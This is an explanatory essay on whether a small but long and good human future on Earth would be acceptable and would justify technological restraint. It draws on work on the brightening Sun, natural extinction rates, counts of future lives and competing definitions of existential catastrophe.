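# Would a Small but Long and Good Human Future Be Acceptable, and Would It Justify Technological Restraint?

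## What is a small but long and good future?

A small but long and good future is one in which humanity stays on or near Earth, keeps roughly its present numbers and technology, and lives well for a very long time. Philosophers and risk researchers usually contrast it with a large future, in which humanity or its descendants settle space and become vastly more numerous. Some of the technologies that might lead to the large future, including advanced artificial intelligence and engineered biology, might also destroy humanity first. A civilisation that chose not to develop them could perhaps avoid that danger, but it might also have to give up the large future.

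The philosopher Émile P. Torres described an unusually exact version of the small future in a paper written in 2020. In this scenario, technology advances for one more decade. Researchers cure Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease and find new ways to prevent large outbreaks of infection, and global life expectancy reaches 95. The population settles at about 8 billion. Then progress stops permanently, and those conditions last for a billion years, until a brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Trillions upon trillions of people live during that time, with "more opportunities for self-actualization than ever before".

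Torres meant this as a criticism. Posting as philosophytorres on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion board about how to do the most good, Torres has attacked the "radical utopianism" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. His term "technological maturity" means capabilities close to the maximum feasible. The billion-year plateau stops far short of technological maturity, and whether that makes it an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means. Torres had argued in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 article for the think tank IEET, that no fact settles this.

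The case is simpler than any real choice would be. Torres stipulates the billion years, so no war or asteroid interrupts them, and the reader can judge how good the outcome is without judging how likely it is. The case also sets aside the cause of the halt, although one could reasonably think better of a world whose scientists had run out of discoveries than of one whose government had forbidden them to look for more.

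### Size, duration and quality

The phrase "small but long and good" joins three properties, and each of them can change while the others stay fixed.

Size here means the number of people alive at one time. Our World in Data offers a baseline in which the population stays at 11 billion, people live 88 years on average, and humanity survives another 800,000 years, reaching the million-year span of a typical mammal species. About 100 trillion people would live in that period. Torres's plateau has a smaller population at any given moment but lasts 1,250 times as long, so it contains far more lives. "Small" is therefore slightly misleading, because it describes the population at a given time and the space people occupy. The total number of people who ever live may still be too large to picture.

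How long a civilisation lasts does not determine how large it is. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) considers a few self-sufficient colonies on Mars or on large moons such as Ganymede and Callisto. Because these bodies are further from the Sun, their inhabitants might outlast life on Earth. But if the colonies stayed as small as those now proposed, only a small population would live through those extra years. The paper also considers copying human minds into computers on Earth, where the copies might experience thousands of years in a few calendar years. That civilisation could contain an enormous amount of experience, but it would end at about the same time as an ordinary one because it would need the same planet.

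Quality is harder to pin down than size or length, and unlike them it can be negative. Baum and colleagues count an experience as negative when the person would judge it worse than having no experience. They think that human experience today is, in total, decidedly positive. They also cite research in which people in very poor circumstances, including the slums of Calcutta, report a reasonable quality of life, and they infer that most continuations of the present would stay positive too. But they worry that a small group with powerful technology, or the technology itself, might keep everyone else in misery. If that lasted a billion years, the future would be small and long but bad, and its length would make it worse.

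Torres's description concerns human health, numbers and opportunity, but animals' lives may count too. The paper repeats an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. A substantial fraction of such animals suffer in factory farms, perhaps so much that the total value of life on Earth is already negative once one includes them. Someone who gives weight to animals would want to know what those 8 billion people eat before agreeing that the plateau is good, and might accept it only if, for instance, meat grown from cells had replaced the farms.

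### Four kinds of trajectory

Baum and colleagues sort the possible long-term paths of civilisation into four classes. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation remains broadly similar to its present state into the distant future. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm civilisation. This class includes extinction, as well as futures in which survivors lose industry, or both industry and agriculture, and then either recover or fail to. In a technological transformation trajectory, breakthroughs fundamentally change civilisation's course, for better or worse. The possible breakthroughs they discuss are manufacturing with atomic precision, biotechnology that alters human nature, and artificial intelligence that surpasses people in important respects. In an astronomical trajectory, civilisation spreads beyond its home planet, probably through colonies that found further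 colonies. The classes overlap, since a technological breakthrough might lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space.

The small future is closest to the status quo. The authors allow for considerable improvement within that class, which includes "excellent versions of status quo trajectories" where new technology removes poverty, disease and environmental damage but changes little else. Torres's world, with its cures and its life expectancy of 95, fits that description fairly well.

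But the plateau fits this class imperfectly. The paper concedes that "status quo" is a fuzzy category, because it could mean continuity in the state of civilisation, in how that state is changing, or even in how the change itself is changing. Its working definition excludes radical change to either the state or the underlying trends, and steady technical advance is one of those trends. A world that invents nothing for a billion years has broken with the whole course of industrial history, even if it looks much like today's. Under a strict reading of the definition, the plateau therefore falls outside the class.

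This matters because Baum and colleagues doubt that any status quo trajectory will last. They expect civilisation either to die out or to transform. They think Earth's record of major extinction events makes another billion years of the status quo improbable. They also point out that agriculture and industry have already transformed human life, and that the present pace of change suggests another transformation may come fairly soon. They allow that they might be underestimating how durable the present order is, especially if radical breakthroughs and space travel prove elusive. If they are right that the status quo won't last, humanity won't get a small but long future by default, and someone would have to actively maintain it.

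The scope of the judgement is less clear. The part of the argument based on past extinctions applies to any civilisation that stays on one planet. But the part based on agriculture, industry and the current pace of change draws on societies that were not trying to stay the same, and the paper does not discuss a society that is.

A civilisation might also end up small through misfortune. The authors think survivors of a great catastrophe would probably redevelop agriculture if they had lost it, but are much less sure about industry. Industry arose once, in Britain, perhaps through an unlikely combination of causes, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. A farming world could last a long time, but it would not count as a small future in the sense used here, because its technology, and very likely its comfort, would be well below today's.

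### An outcome and a choice

Torres's plateau happens without anyone choosing it. In January 2024, a contributor to the same forum asked why humanity cannot choose something like it by accepting its condition as it stood in 2010, when machines smarter than people still seemed like fantasy.

In the future the question describes, humans remain the dominant intelligent species on Earth's landmasses for at least about 10,000 years. Artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, never arrives, or governments ban or limit it for human safety. Narrower AI stays near its level of early 2024. Nobody uploads a mind, extends life beyond the modest gains of ordinary medicine, or pursues other projects to alter human nature. There is no contact with alien intelligence. For as long as the species lasts, everyone grows up, ages and dies within about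 a century of being born.

The contributor set aside whether anyone could stop AI development and asked only whether such a world would be so bad. Days later, in a note dated 15 January 2024, the contributor wrote that they no longer thought a permanent stall in technological progress was realistic, and doubted that even a long pause in AI development was feasible. They did not withdraw the claim that the world of 2010 would have been a good one to keep.

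Several items on the list have the form "impossible, or never pursued". If uploading a mind is impossible, humanity gives up nothing by going without it. If it is possible, choosing never to pursue it is an example of technological restraint, which is a deliberate choice not to develop or use some or all of the technologies that humanity could develop. A small future might come about without restraint because the physics or engineering turned out to be too hard. Restraint might also fail to produce a small future if it broke down or covered the wrong technologies.

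Restraint can be intended as temporary or permanent. Temporary restraint ends after a set time or once stated conditions hold, as with a moratorium on a class of AI system until its makers can show that it is safe. Permanent restraint is meant to last for the rest of human history, and only this kind aims at a small future. Temporary restraint delays a large future without ruling it out, and how much is lost through the delay depends on what eventually stops growth. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with two civilisations that double in size every period. After *t* periods, the first has size 2^*t* and the second, which starts *n* periods late, has size 2^(*t*−*n*). If both grow until they reach a fixed limit of size, the late one catches up and the delay has no lasting effect. If both must stop at a fixed date, perhaps because the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies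 out of reach, the late one stays smaller by a factor of 2^*n*.

Restraint also differs in scope. A ban might cover a single technology, a family of them, as the 2010 list does, or all further development, which would be necessary to produce Torres's plateau on purpose. Some proposals would reduce technology below its present level. An essay in The Conversation, *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism*, calls for "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power" and for a relocalised society with democratic control over which technologies people develop. It does so because of climate change, which it treats as a possible existential threat in its own right.

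The scope and duration of a ban together determine how small the future would be, and the narrower bans may not make it small at all. Nothing on the 2010 list rules out rockets, so unaltered humans who die before 100 could in principle settle other planets. Baum and colleagues describe how they might do so, by engineering habitable atmospheres and spreading out from indoor colonies. The contributor evidently did not want this, and said in a later reply that to be human is to be biological, mortal and Earthbound. But "Earthbound" is an extra condition that needs its own defence. However, Baum and colleagues also expect transformative technology to make space settlement much easier, so a permanent ban on advanced AI might keep humanity on Earth even if it did not restrict space travel.

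### Good, good enough, and worth choosing

One can ask whether the small future is good, whether it is good enough, and whether humanity should choose it, but answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Calling the small future good means that the lives in it are good, and perhaps also that it is better than no human future at all. One can accept the first claim without the second. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, holds that extinction is bad only insofar as it involves suffering or premature death. Someone with that view can think that everyone on the billion-year plateau would live splendidly and still deny that anything would be lost if the plateau never came about because everyone freely chose not to have children.

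Whether a small future is good enough depends on how it compares with the best future humanity could have had, or with some standard a future must meet before one can be content with it. One reader of the 2010 question conceded that such a world need not be terrible, apart from factory farming and the suffering of wild animals, and objected only that a transformed world would be much better. The small future could still be good if that objection is right, and the objection counts against accepting it only if falling short of the best is a reason not to settle.

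Choosing a small future is a separate matter, because people can choose only a policy, not the plateau itself. Restraint carries some chance of a small future and some chance of collapse, oppression or a return to the technology under worse conditions. Going ahead carries its own chances of extinction and of a large future that may or may not be good. Someone who finds the small future disappointing might therefore still choose restraint if going ahead looked dangerous enough. Someone might also find the small future wholly satisfying but reject restraint as unworkable, and the contributor of 2024 ended up close to this position.

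## How long could a small future last, and how many lives would it hold?

Torres's plateau ends after a billion years because of the Sun. Most older calculations of how long land plants could survive on Earth agree with that span. In newer calculations, land plants survive up to nearly twice as long, but humans need more than plants to survive, and other work suggests that humans may have much less time.

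### The brightening Sun

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen. Over time its core contracts, fusion speeds up and the Sun grows brighter. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a standard formula for the increase:

*S*/*S*₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38*t*/4.55)

Here *S*/*S*₀ is the strength of sunlight relative to today, and *t* is the time from now in billions of years. Sunlight will be about 9% stronger after one billion years and 20% after two. In about 5 billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow Earth, but life on the surface will struggle to survive long before then.

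Besides heat, plants may face a shortage of carbon dioxide. Rain carries carbon dioxide out of the air and onto silicate rock, where the two react in a process called weathering. The carbon ends up in sediment on the sea floor until volcanoes return it to the air. Weathering speeds up in a warmer climate, which slowly removes more carbon dioxide and cools the planet. As the Sun brightens, this process may protect plants from the heat but leave them too little carbon dioxide to grow.

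In 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that plants had 100 million years left, because they assumed that photosynthesis would fail once carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million. Ten years later Caldeira and Kasting pointed out that some plants, including maize and sugar cane, can live on as little as 10 parts per million, and raised the estimate to 900 million years. Most later estimates stayed near a billion years. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), Graham and colleagues argued that weathering may depend only weakly on temperature. In their model the fall in carbon dioxide slows and for a while reverses, and land plants survive until heat kills them, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now.

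Haqq-Misra and Wolf reached similar dates with a three-dimensional climate model, which represents clouds and the movement of water in more detail than the simpler models behind earlier estimates. They used 29 separate climate calculations to trace two extreme paths. On the first, weathering does not respond to the heat. Carbon dioxide stays at its present level, and the average temperature passes 50°C, too hot for most land plants, after 1.68 billion years and 65°C, too hot for all of them, after 1.87 billion. On the second, weathering holds the temperature constant, and carbon dioxide drops to 10 parts per million after 1.35 billion years and to 1 part per million after 1.84 billion. They suggest that cacti and similar plants, some of which recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out, might survive down to 1 part per million, but they call this threshold tentative, and no laboratory data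 confirm it.

The longer estimates held up reasonably well in one further test. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) added ocean-floor weathering and random changes in volcanic carbon dioxide emissions to the 2024 model. A strong sea-floor response shortened the future lifespan of land plants by about 300 million years, though more than a billion years remained likely. Variable volcanic emissions could shorten it further. With a strong sea-floor response and emissions about as variable as reconstructions of the past suggest, a sizable share of the simulated biospheres died early. At roughly three times that variability, 84% died within 800 million years. But at such settings the model often cuts volcanic emissions almost to zero, which Zhu and colleagues suggest later models should rule out.

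The loss of the oceans may set another limit. In a runaway greenhouse, evaporation and warming reinforce each other until the water is gone. Estimates from three-dimensional climate models of when this would begin range from 1.1 to 2.19 billion years from now. If the earliest estimate is right, the oceans would disappear before the last plants died.

None of this guarantees breathable air. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimated that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million. People would suffocate at levels well above 1%, but oxygen drops sharply in their model, so breathable air might not run out much sooner.

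A much earlier danger comes from the movement of the continents. Farnsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly*, modelled the single landmass that should form in about 250 million years. Much of it would lie far from any ocean, under a Sun about 2.5% brighter than today's. With carbon dioxide between 410 and 816 parts per million, they expect that a mass extinction of mammals is likely, and the University of Bristol's *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals* describes most of that world as uninhabitable for them. Because people have air conditioning, a society with present technology might survive, but it is hard to see 8 billion people living well there. The billion years in Torres's case is about right as an estimate of how long the air will last and low for the plants, but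 it may be four times too long for a comfortable human world that does nothing about its climate.

### Staying beyond the natural limit

Haqq-Misra and Wolf list several ways a civilisation could respond to the brightening Sun, including putting reflective particles in the stratosphere or a sunshade in space. Over longer periods, the civilisation could move Earth to a wider orbit or remove mass from the Sun to slow its brightening.

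*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, July 2026) starts from the premise that planets like Earth are rare and that moving a large population between stars may be infeasible, so a future civilisation may have to stay where it is. Harry simulated removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms of gas from the Sun every year, which would take about 1% of the Sun's power. Earth would then stay within the zone where liquid water can exist for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

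Harry's other scheme would replace sunlight. A giant shade would block the Sun, and lasers would shine artificial daylight onto Earth. Fusion reactors floating in the atmosphere of Jupiter or another giant planet would power the lasers. The giant planets hold fuel worth about 4.9 × 10^40 joules. Earth receives 5.4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, so the energy in the fuel equals about 9.1 quadrillion (9.1 × 10^15) years of sunlight.

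Earth would also need a wider orbit to escape the Sun when it becomes a red giant. Harry proposes moving Earth outward by firing a stream of oxygen from Jupiter past it for 100 million years. Harry also expects Earth's plates to stop moving in about 1.45 billion years as the interior cools. To keep the plates moving, the inhabitants would sink about 8 tonnes of antimatter a year towards the core.

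This proposal is a sketch, and Harry assumes that people could maintain the machinery for as long as they needed it. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. At the energy density Harry gives for the fuel, the artificial sun would burn about 1,300 kilograms a second, not the 300 stated in the paper. This error does not affect the estimate of 9.1 quadrillion years. But Harry also claims that gas captured from between the stars could extend the total to 14.8 nonillion years (about 1.5 × 10^31). That estimate appears to use the lower rate, which would make it more than four times too long.

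It may be physically possible to stay on Earth for a very long time, but only for a civilisation with enormous technical power. The artificial sun alone would need thousands of times the energy that humanity produces today. Harry's construction plan relies on machines that build copies of themselves, which might well be the first technology that a society practising restraint would ban. People who stopped at today's technology could perhaps manage the reflective particles but not move a planet.

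The larger projects would also be dangerous. Harry reckons that if the sunshade failed, everything on Earth would die within hours, and proposes keeping spare shades on the Moon. An older scheme would widen Earth's orbit by steering a large icy body past the planet every 6,000 years, and one aiming error could sterilise the surface. But nobody would have to start any of these projects for hundreds of millions of years. A society could do without such technology for a very long time without the Sun shortening its future, provided that its restraint was not permanent.

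### How dangerous is nature in the meantime?

A civilisation that stays on Earth also has to survive natural hazards until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the risk from these hazards. This avoids adding up the risks from a list of hazards that might be incomplete.

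They assume a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is exp(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, a species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so they consider a rate that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so they think the true rate is likely lower. Using the 2 million years that the genus *Homo* has existed moves the one-in-ten threshold to 1 in 870,000.

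Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If a species needs about 200,000 years to develop science, any species that studies its own past will find a long record behind it, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in four ways. If science depends on a single lucky step, the bias raises their limits by at most about a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and so would have short histories. The bias becomes severe only if it is almost impossible to develop science early. They find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

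The limits also fit other evidence. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Most of the listed catastrophes are much rarer than even the loosest limit. The exception is large volcanic eruptions, which may come every 17,000 years, but our ancestors lived through one of the worst 74,000 years ago. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could wipe out humanity.

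The strictest figure, 1 in 870,000, is also the easiest to doubt, because a genus can survive while its species die out, and every species of *Homo* except ours has died out. The one-in-ten standard is also weak, since a tenth of species facing that risk would have lasted just as long.

The method's greatest weakness is that it infers future risk from past risk. It covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so it can't show that the risk from nuclear weapons or other human-made hazards is low. Even natural risks may have changed. A disease that once would have died out in one valley can now spread through air travel, and a government might mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note Baum's caution that the bound ignores how old threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. On the other hand, humans can reduce some natural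 risks in ways no earlier species could, such as by tracking asteroids and making vaccines. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the estimated chance that one will hit Earth in the next century is now 1 in 120,000.

### What a small yearly risk does to a long future

Even the strictest of these limits is nowhere near low enough for a billion-year future. Let *h* be the hazard rate, here the chance of extinction in any one year given survival until then, and suppose that it never changes. Then:

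- the chance of lasting *T* years is exp(−*hT*);
- the expected length of survival is 1/*h* years.

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 100 years. About 80 million people are then born every year, and the expected number of future lives is 80 million divided by *h*. If *h* is one in a million, humanity can expect another million years and about 8 × 10^13 lives. If *h* is one in 100,000, it can expect 100,000 years and 8 × 10^12 lives. A billion years would hold 8 × 10^16 lives.

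The plateau therefore contains a thousand times as many lives as the same society could expect with a yearly extinction risk of one in a million. At that risk, the chance of lasting the full billion years is exp(−1,000), a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. For an even chance, humanity would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion, some 1,700 times lower than the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues draw from the whole history of *Homo*. Torres leaves this risk out of the thought experiment, but anyone choosing a policy has to account for it.

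The real hazard might be far below the limit, but we can't tell from 200,000 years of survival how people would cope with events that come once in tens of millions of years. A billion-year society would face many of those. At the frequencies these researchers cite, it would face about 170 impacts by asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, and thirty to fifty of the huge lava floods that geologists link to past mass extinctions. It would probably also see two to four stellar explosions near enough to damage the ozone layer badly. Some people might live through each of these. But if natural mass extinctions kept coming once every 30 million years and any one of them would kill everyone, the expected future would be about 30 million years, and the chance of reaching a billion would be a few in a quadrillion. To last that long, a small civilisation would have to be good at surviving or preventing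 such events. Deflecting asteroids takes rockets, so a ban on space technology meant to protect the civilisation's future could shorten it.

Assuming a constant hazard can also mislead in the other direction. If *h* varies, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly hazards, so a society that kept making itself safer might last far longer than its present risk suggests. Uncertainty about *h* can also raise the expected number of lives. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk is one in a million a year, but gives a 1% chance to its being practically zero for the whole billion years. That 1% chance contributes 8 × 10^14 expected lives, about ten times as many as the other 99%. The expected number of lives can therefore be very large even if humanity will almost certainly die out after a million years or so.

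### Counting the lives

Estimates of how many people are still to come differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) assumes that Earth could support at least a billion people for a billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of normal length. He estimates that the reachable universe could hold at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or about 10^32 lives of a century each. If most minds were instead human brains emulated on computers, his lower limit is 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 ordinary lives.

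| Future | Assumptions | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, yearly hazard of 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion people, 100-year lives | 8 × 10^12 expected |
| Earth, yearly hazard of 1 in a million | 8 billion people, 100-year lives | 8 × 10^13 expected |
| Earth, typical span of a mammal species (Our World in Data) | 11 billion people, 88-year lives, 800,000 more years | 10^14 |
| Earth, a billion years (Bostrom) | at least 1 billion people, lives of normal length | 10^16 |
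| Earth, Torres's plateau | 8 billion people, lives rounded to 100 years, no hazard | 8 × 10^16 |
| Earth under an artificial sun | 8 billion people, 100-year lives, 9.1 quadrillion years (Harry) | 7 × 10^23 |
| Reachable universe, biological people (Bostrom) | 10^34 years of life | 10^32 |
| Reachable universe, emulated people (Bostrom) | 10^54 years of experience | 10^52 |

The first two rows give expected numbers of lives, while the rest give the number a future would hold if it ran its full course, so 8 × 10^13 and 10^52 are not comparable as forecasts. Bostrom allows for this by asking what follows if the largest figure has only a 1% chance of being right. Even so, the gaps are so wide that moderate doubts about the inputs hardly affect them. If each future ran its full course, the biological space future would contain about 10^15 times as many lives as the plateau, and the emulated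 one about 10^35 times as many.

Earth under an artificial sun is hard to classify as a small future. Its population would be no larger than today's and would never leave Earth, but sustaining it would take advanced technology. Over its whole history, this future would hold about nine million times as many lives as the plateau.

### Does staying on Earth guarantee extinction?

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, and others argue that humanity will certainly die out if it stays on Earth, and that it should therefore settle other planets. The premise is hard to dispute if people never leave and nobody repairs the climate. The Sun will make the surface uninhabitable, and something else will probably kill everyone sooner, because if the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time.

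But every other future ends too. Harry expects the last ordinary stars to go out after about 100 trillion years. Bostrom concedes that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, because a change in the state of empty space could start in a remote galaxy and destroy everything without warning. If certain extinction were enough reason to reject a small future, it would also rule out a large one. Expanding into space might delay the end and allow many more lives before it.

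A second self-sufficient settlement could postpone extinction a great deal. If two settlements each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, and neither can help the other, the expected time until both are gone is 1.5 million years, compared with 1 million for a single settlement. But if the survivors can resettle a lost settlement in about a thousand years, extinction requires a second disaster during that gap, and the expected time rises to about 500 million years. This is a much better argument for leaving Earth than the fact that Earth is doomed, although a modest colony on the Moon or Mars might provide much of the benefit without a large future.

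That calculation depends on the risks to each settlement being independent. A second settlement helps against asteroids and volcanoes, but less against a war between the settlements or a technology that threatens both. Harry thinks that colonies around other stars would drift apart and might eventually come back as conquerors, and he considers this a greater danger than the astronomical ones that spreading out would avoid. In *The Case for Technosignatures*, a paper on the search for alien technology, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) see no real physical or engineering obstacle to settling nearby stars and point out that technology could outlast the star it began under. Harry, however, suspects that moving large numbers of people between stars may never be practical.

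The brightening Sun is a reason to leave Earth eventually, but it gives little reason to leave soon. A civilisation that waited 10,000 years before building its first colony would use up 0.001% of a billion years. If natural hazards had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping it out each year, the chance that they would do so during the wait would be about 1%.

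## Is a permanent halt to progress an existential catastrophe?

Under Bostrom's classification of existential risks, a permanent halt to progress is an existential catastrophe, even if everyone afterwards lives happily and humanity lasts until the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. The answer is less clear under other definitions, and critics take Bostrom's conclusion as a sign that the concept is flawed.

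### How Bostrom classifies a halt

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as a threat that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent halt to progress belongs to one of the paper's four groups of such risks, the "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman. Becoming posthuman roughly means gaining capacities far beyond those of people today. Bostrom thought the transition might prove too difficult, which he called technological arrest. A world government, perhaps run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, might also stop progress and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Only the government's ban would be a case of technological restraint. Bostrom did not count even a worldwide stifling age as an existential disaster if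 it eventually passes. He judged crunches much less probable than sudden extinction.

About a decade later, Bostrom reorganised the risks around technological maturity. His four new classes are listed below, each with a way a small future might fall into it.

| Class | What happens | A small future that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | People stop inventing and die out when Earth becomes uninhabitable |
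| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Progress stops for good at about today's level |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity but irreversibly wastes most of the value it could have created | People could settle space but never do |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | A spacefaring civilisation loses everything except Earth |

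Permanent stagnation includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers, endless cycles of collapse and recovery, and what Bostrom calls "plateauing", where progress flattens out permanently, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Torres's billion-year plateau is a clear example. It also ends in human extinction as Bostrom defines it, because he counts any extinction before technological maturity as "premature", even after a billion good years.

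Technological maturity requires only that a civilisation could easily and quickly develop and deploy the most advanced technologies, even if it never does. A society that had this ability but preferred to stay small would therefore not count as a case of permanent stagnation. It might still count as a flawed realisation, depending on how much value we judge it to be wasting. Under this scheme, a ban on developing technology is therefore worse than a decision not to use it, even if daily life would be the same under both.

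Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out transformative changes to human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and sees no reason to think that what we value depends on belonging to *Homo sapiens*. The forum contributor who wanted to keep the world of 2010, however, considered the absence of such changes part of that world's appeal.

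The classification affects decisions through Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose that one policy would certainly lead to the plateau, while another had a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of producing a good large future. The plateau is not an OK outcome under this classification, so the first policy has no chance of producing one. Taken literally, maxipok favours the second policy, however pleasant the plateau would be. Bostrom need not accept this conclusion, because he presents maxipok only as a rule of thumb. But the example shows that the rule leaves out differences in value between outcomes that are not OK, which matter when some of those outcomes are good.

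### Does the plateau fit Bostrom's own definition?

Bostrom allows that an existential catastrophe might not be bad all things considered. He counts certain extinctions as existential catastrophes even though some theories of value treat them as relatively benign. He also writes that one existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Someone could therefore agree that the plateau is an existential catastrophe and still welcome it as the only alternative to extinction.

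However, Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation is in tension with his general definition of an existential catastrophe. He defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but an existential catastrophe requires a drastic loss of potential for *desirable* development. Someone might think that a billion good years on Earth contain most of what is desirable. For that person, the plateau would be permanent stagnation but not an existential catastrophe, even though Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one kind of existential catastrophe.

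The same difficulty arises with severity. Bostrom describes existential risks, including stagnation, as at least "crushing", meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. But people on Torres's plateau live longer, healthier lives than people today. Their quality of life is drastically reduced only compared with what mature technology could have given them. Bostrom makes that comparison because mature technology would create far more value from each unit of matter and energy, and would make much more of both available through space settlement. He calls the loss of this opportunity "prima facie" enormous, which allows for a theory of value on which it is not.

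This comparison also implies that a halt is an existential catastrophe only if it was avoidable. If physics or engineering ruled out much progress beyond the plateau, the plateau would be technological maturity, and humanity would have lost nothing by staying there. The technological arrest in the 2002 list would then be a catastrophe only if further progress were still possible by a harder route.

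### Lost potential and lost expected value

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, he includes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover and dystopias that permanently lock humanity into a failed world. A contented society that willingly renounced further technology is harder to classify. It would not be a failed world in any ordinary sense, and Ord writes that Earth will remain habitable long enough for people to end disease, poverty and injustice forever. But he also hopes that humanity will spend trillions of years exploring billions of worlds, helped by innovations nobody has yet conceived. A society that could never invent again would have given up most of that. Ord deliberately does not specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, so his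 definition does not settle whether a permanent halt of this kind would be an existential catastrophe.

The answer depends largely on whether later generations could resume research. If each was free to do so and declined, humanity kept its potential for a very long time without using it. This supports the common-sense reply, on Bostrom's behalf, that a halt destroys potential only if it is irreversible, but that reply fits badly with his definition of permanent stagnation. The definition requires only that humanity never reaches technological maturity, so it covers a billion-year halt whether the halt is voluntary or enforced.

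Another problem, which Sand (2021) raises in a review of *The Precipice*, is that the word "potential" is neutral about value, since humanity also has the potential for totalitarianism. Sand asks which potential is so valuable that humanity should sacrifice almost anything to preserve it, and finds Ord's talk of interstellar travel an interesting but insufficient answer. Bostrom offers a partial reply in his discussion of moral uncertainty. People may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so they have reason to preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to find out and act on what they learn. This counts against an irreversible halt, but much more strongly against extinction, because people on the plateau could go on thinking about ethics for a billion years and act on many of their conclusions.

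Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, try to avoid some of these problems by replacing potential with expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They had in mind a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, it never permanently lost its potential, yet entering the regime still seems like something that should count as an existential catastrophe. Under their definition it does, and losing the last chance of escape is a second existential catastrophe.

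Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, whether a permanent halt is an existential catastrophe depends on humanity's prospects without it. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the plateau 1 and a large future 100. If humanity had a 50% chance of the large future and would otherwise die out, the expected value of its future would be 50. A permanent halt that guaranteed the plateau would reduce this to 1, so it would be an existential catastrophe. But if the chance of the large future were only 0.5%, the expected value would be 0.5, and the same halt would double it. They call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and the halt might well qualify as one.

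Under this definition, the freedom to resume research matters only if someone might use it. If every generation will almost certainly refuse, the expected value of the future is nearly as low as it would be under an unbreakable ban. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also find it more natural to speak of catastrophes as events than as things that fail to happen. If invention gradually stopped, they suggest, it might be better to say that humanity had missed a eucatastrophe. They note that Bostrom's definition doesn't make this distinction. It compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so missing a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe.

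In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers definitions on which an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. Whether a permanent halt to progress qualifies then depends on whether losing the large future but keeping a billion good years is nearly as bad as losing both. These definitions seem to have the advantage of leaving that question open. But Greaves notes that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some ethical theories deny.

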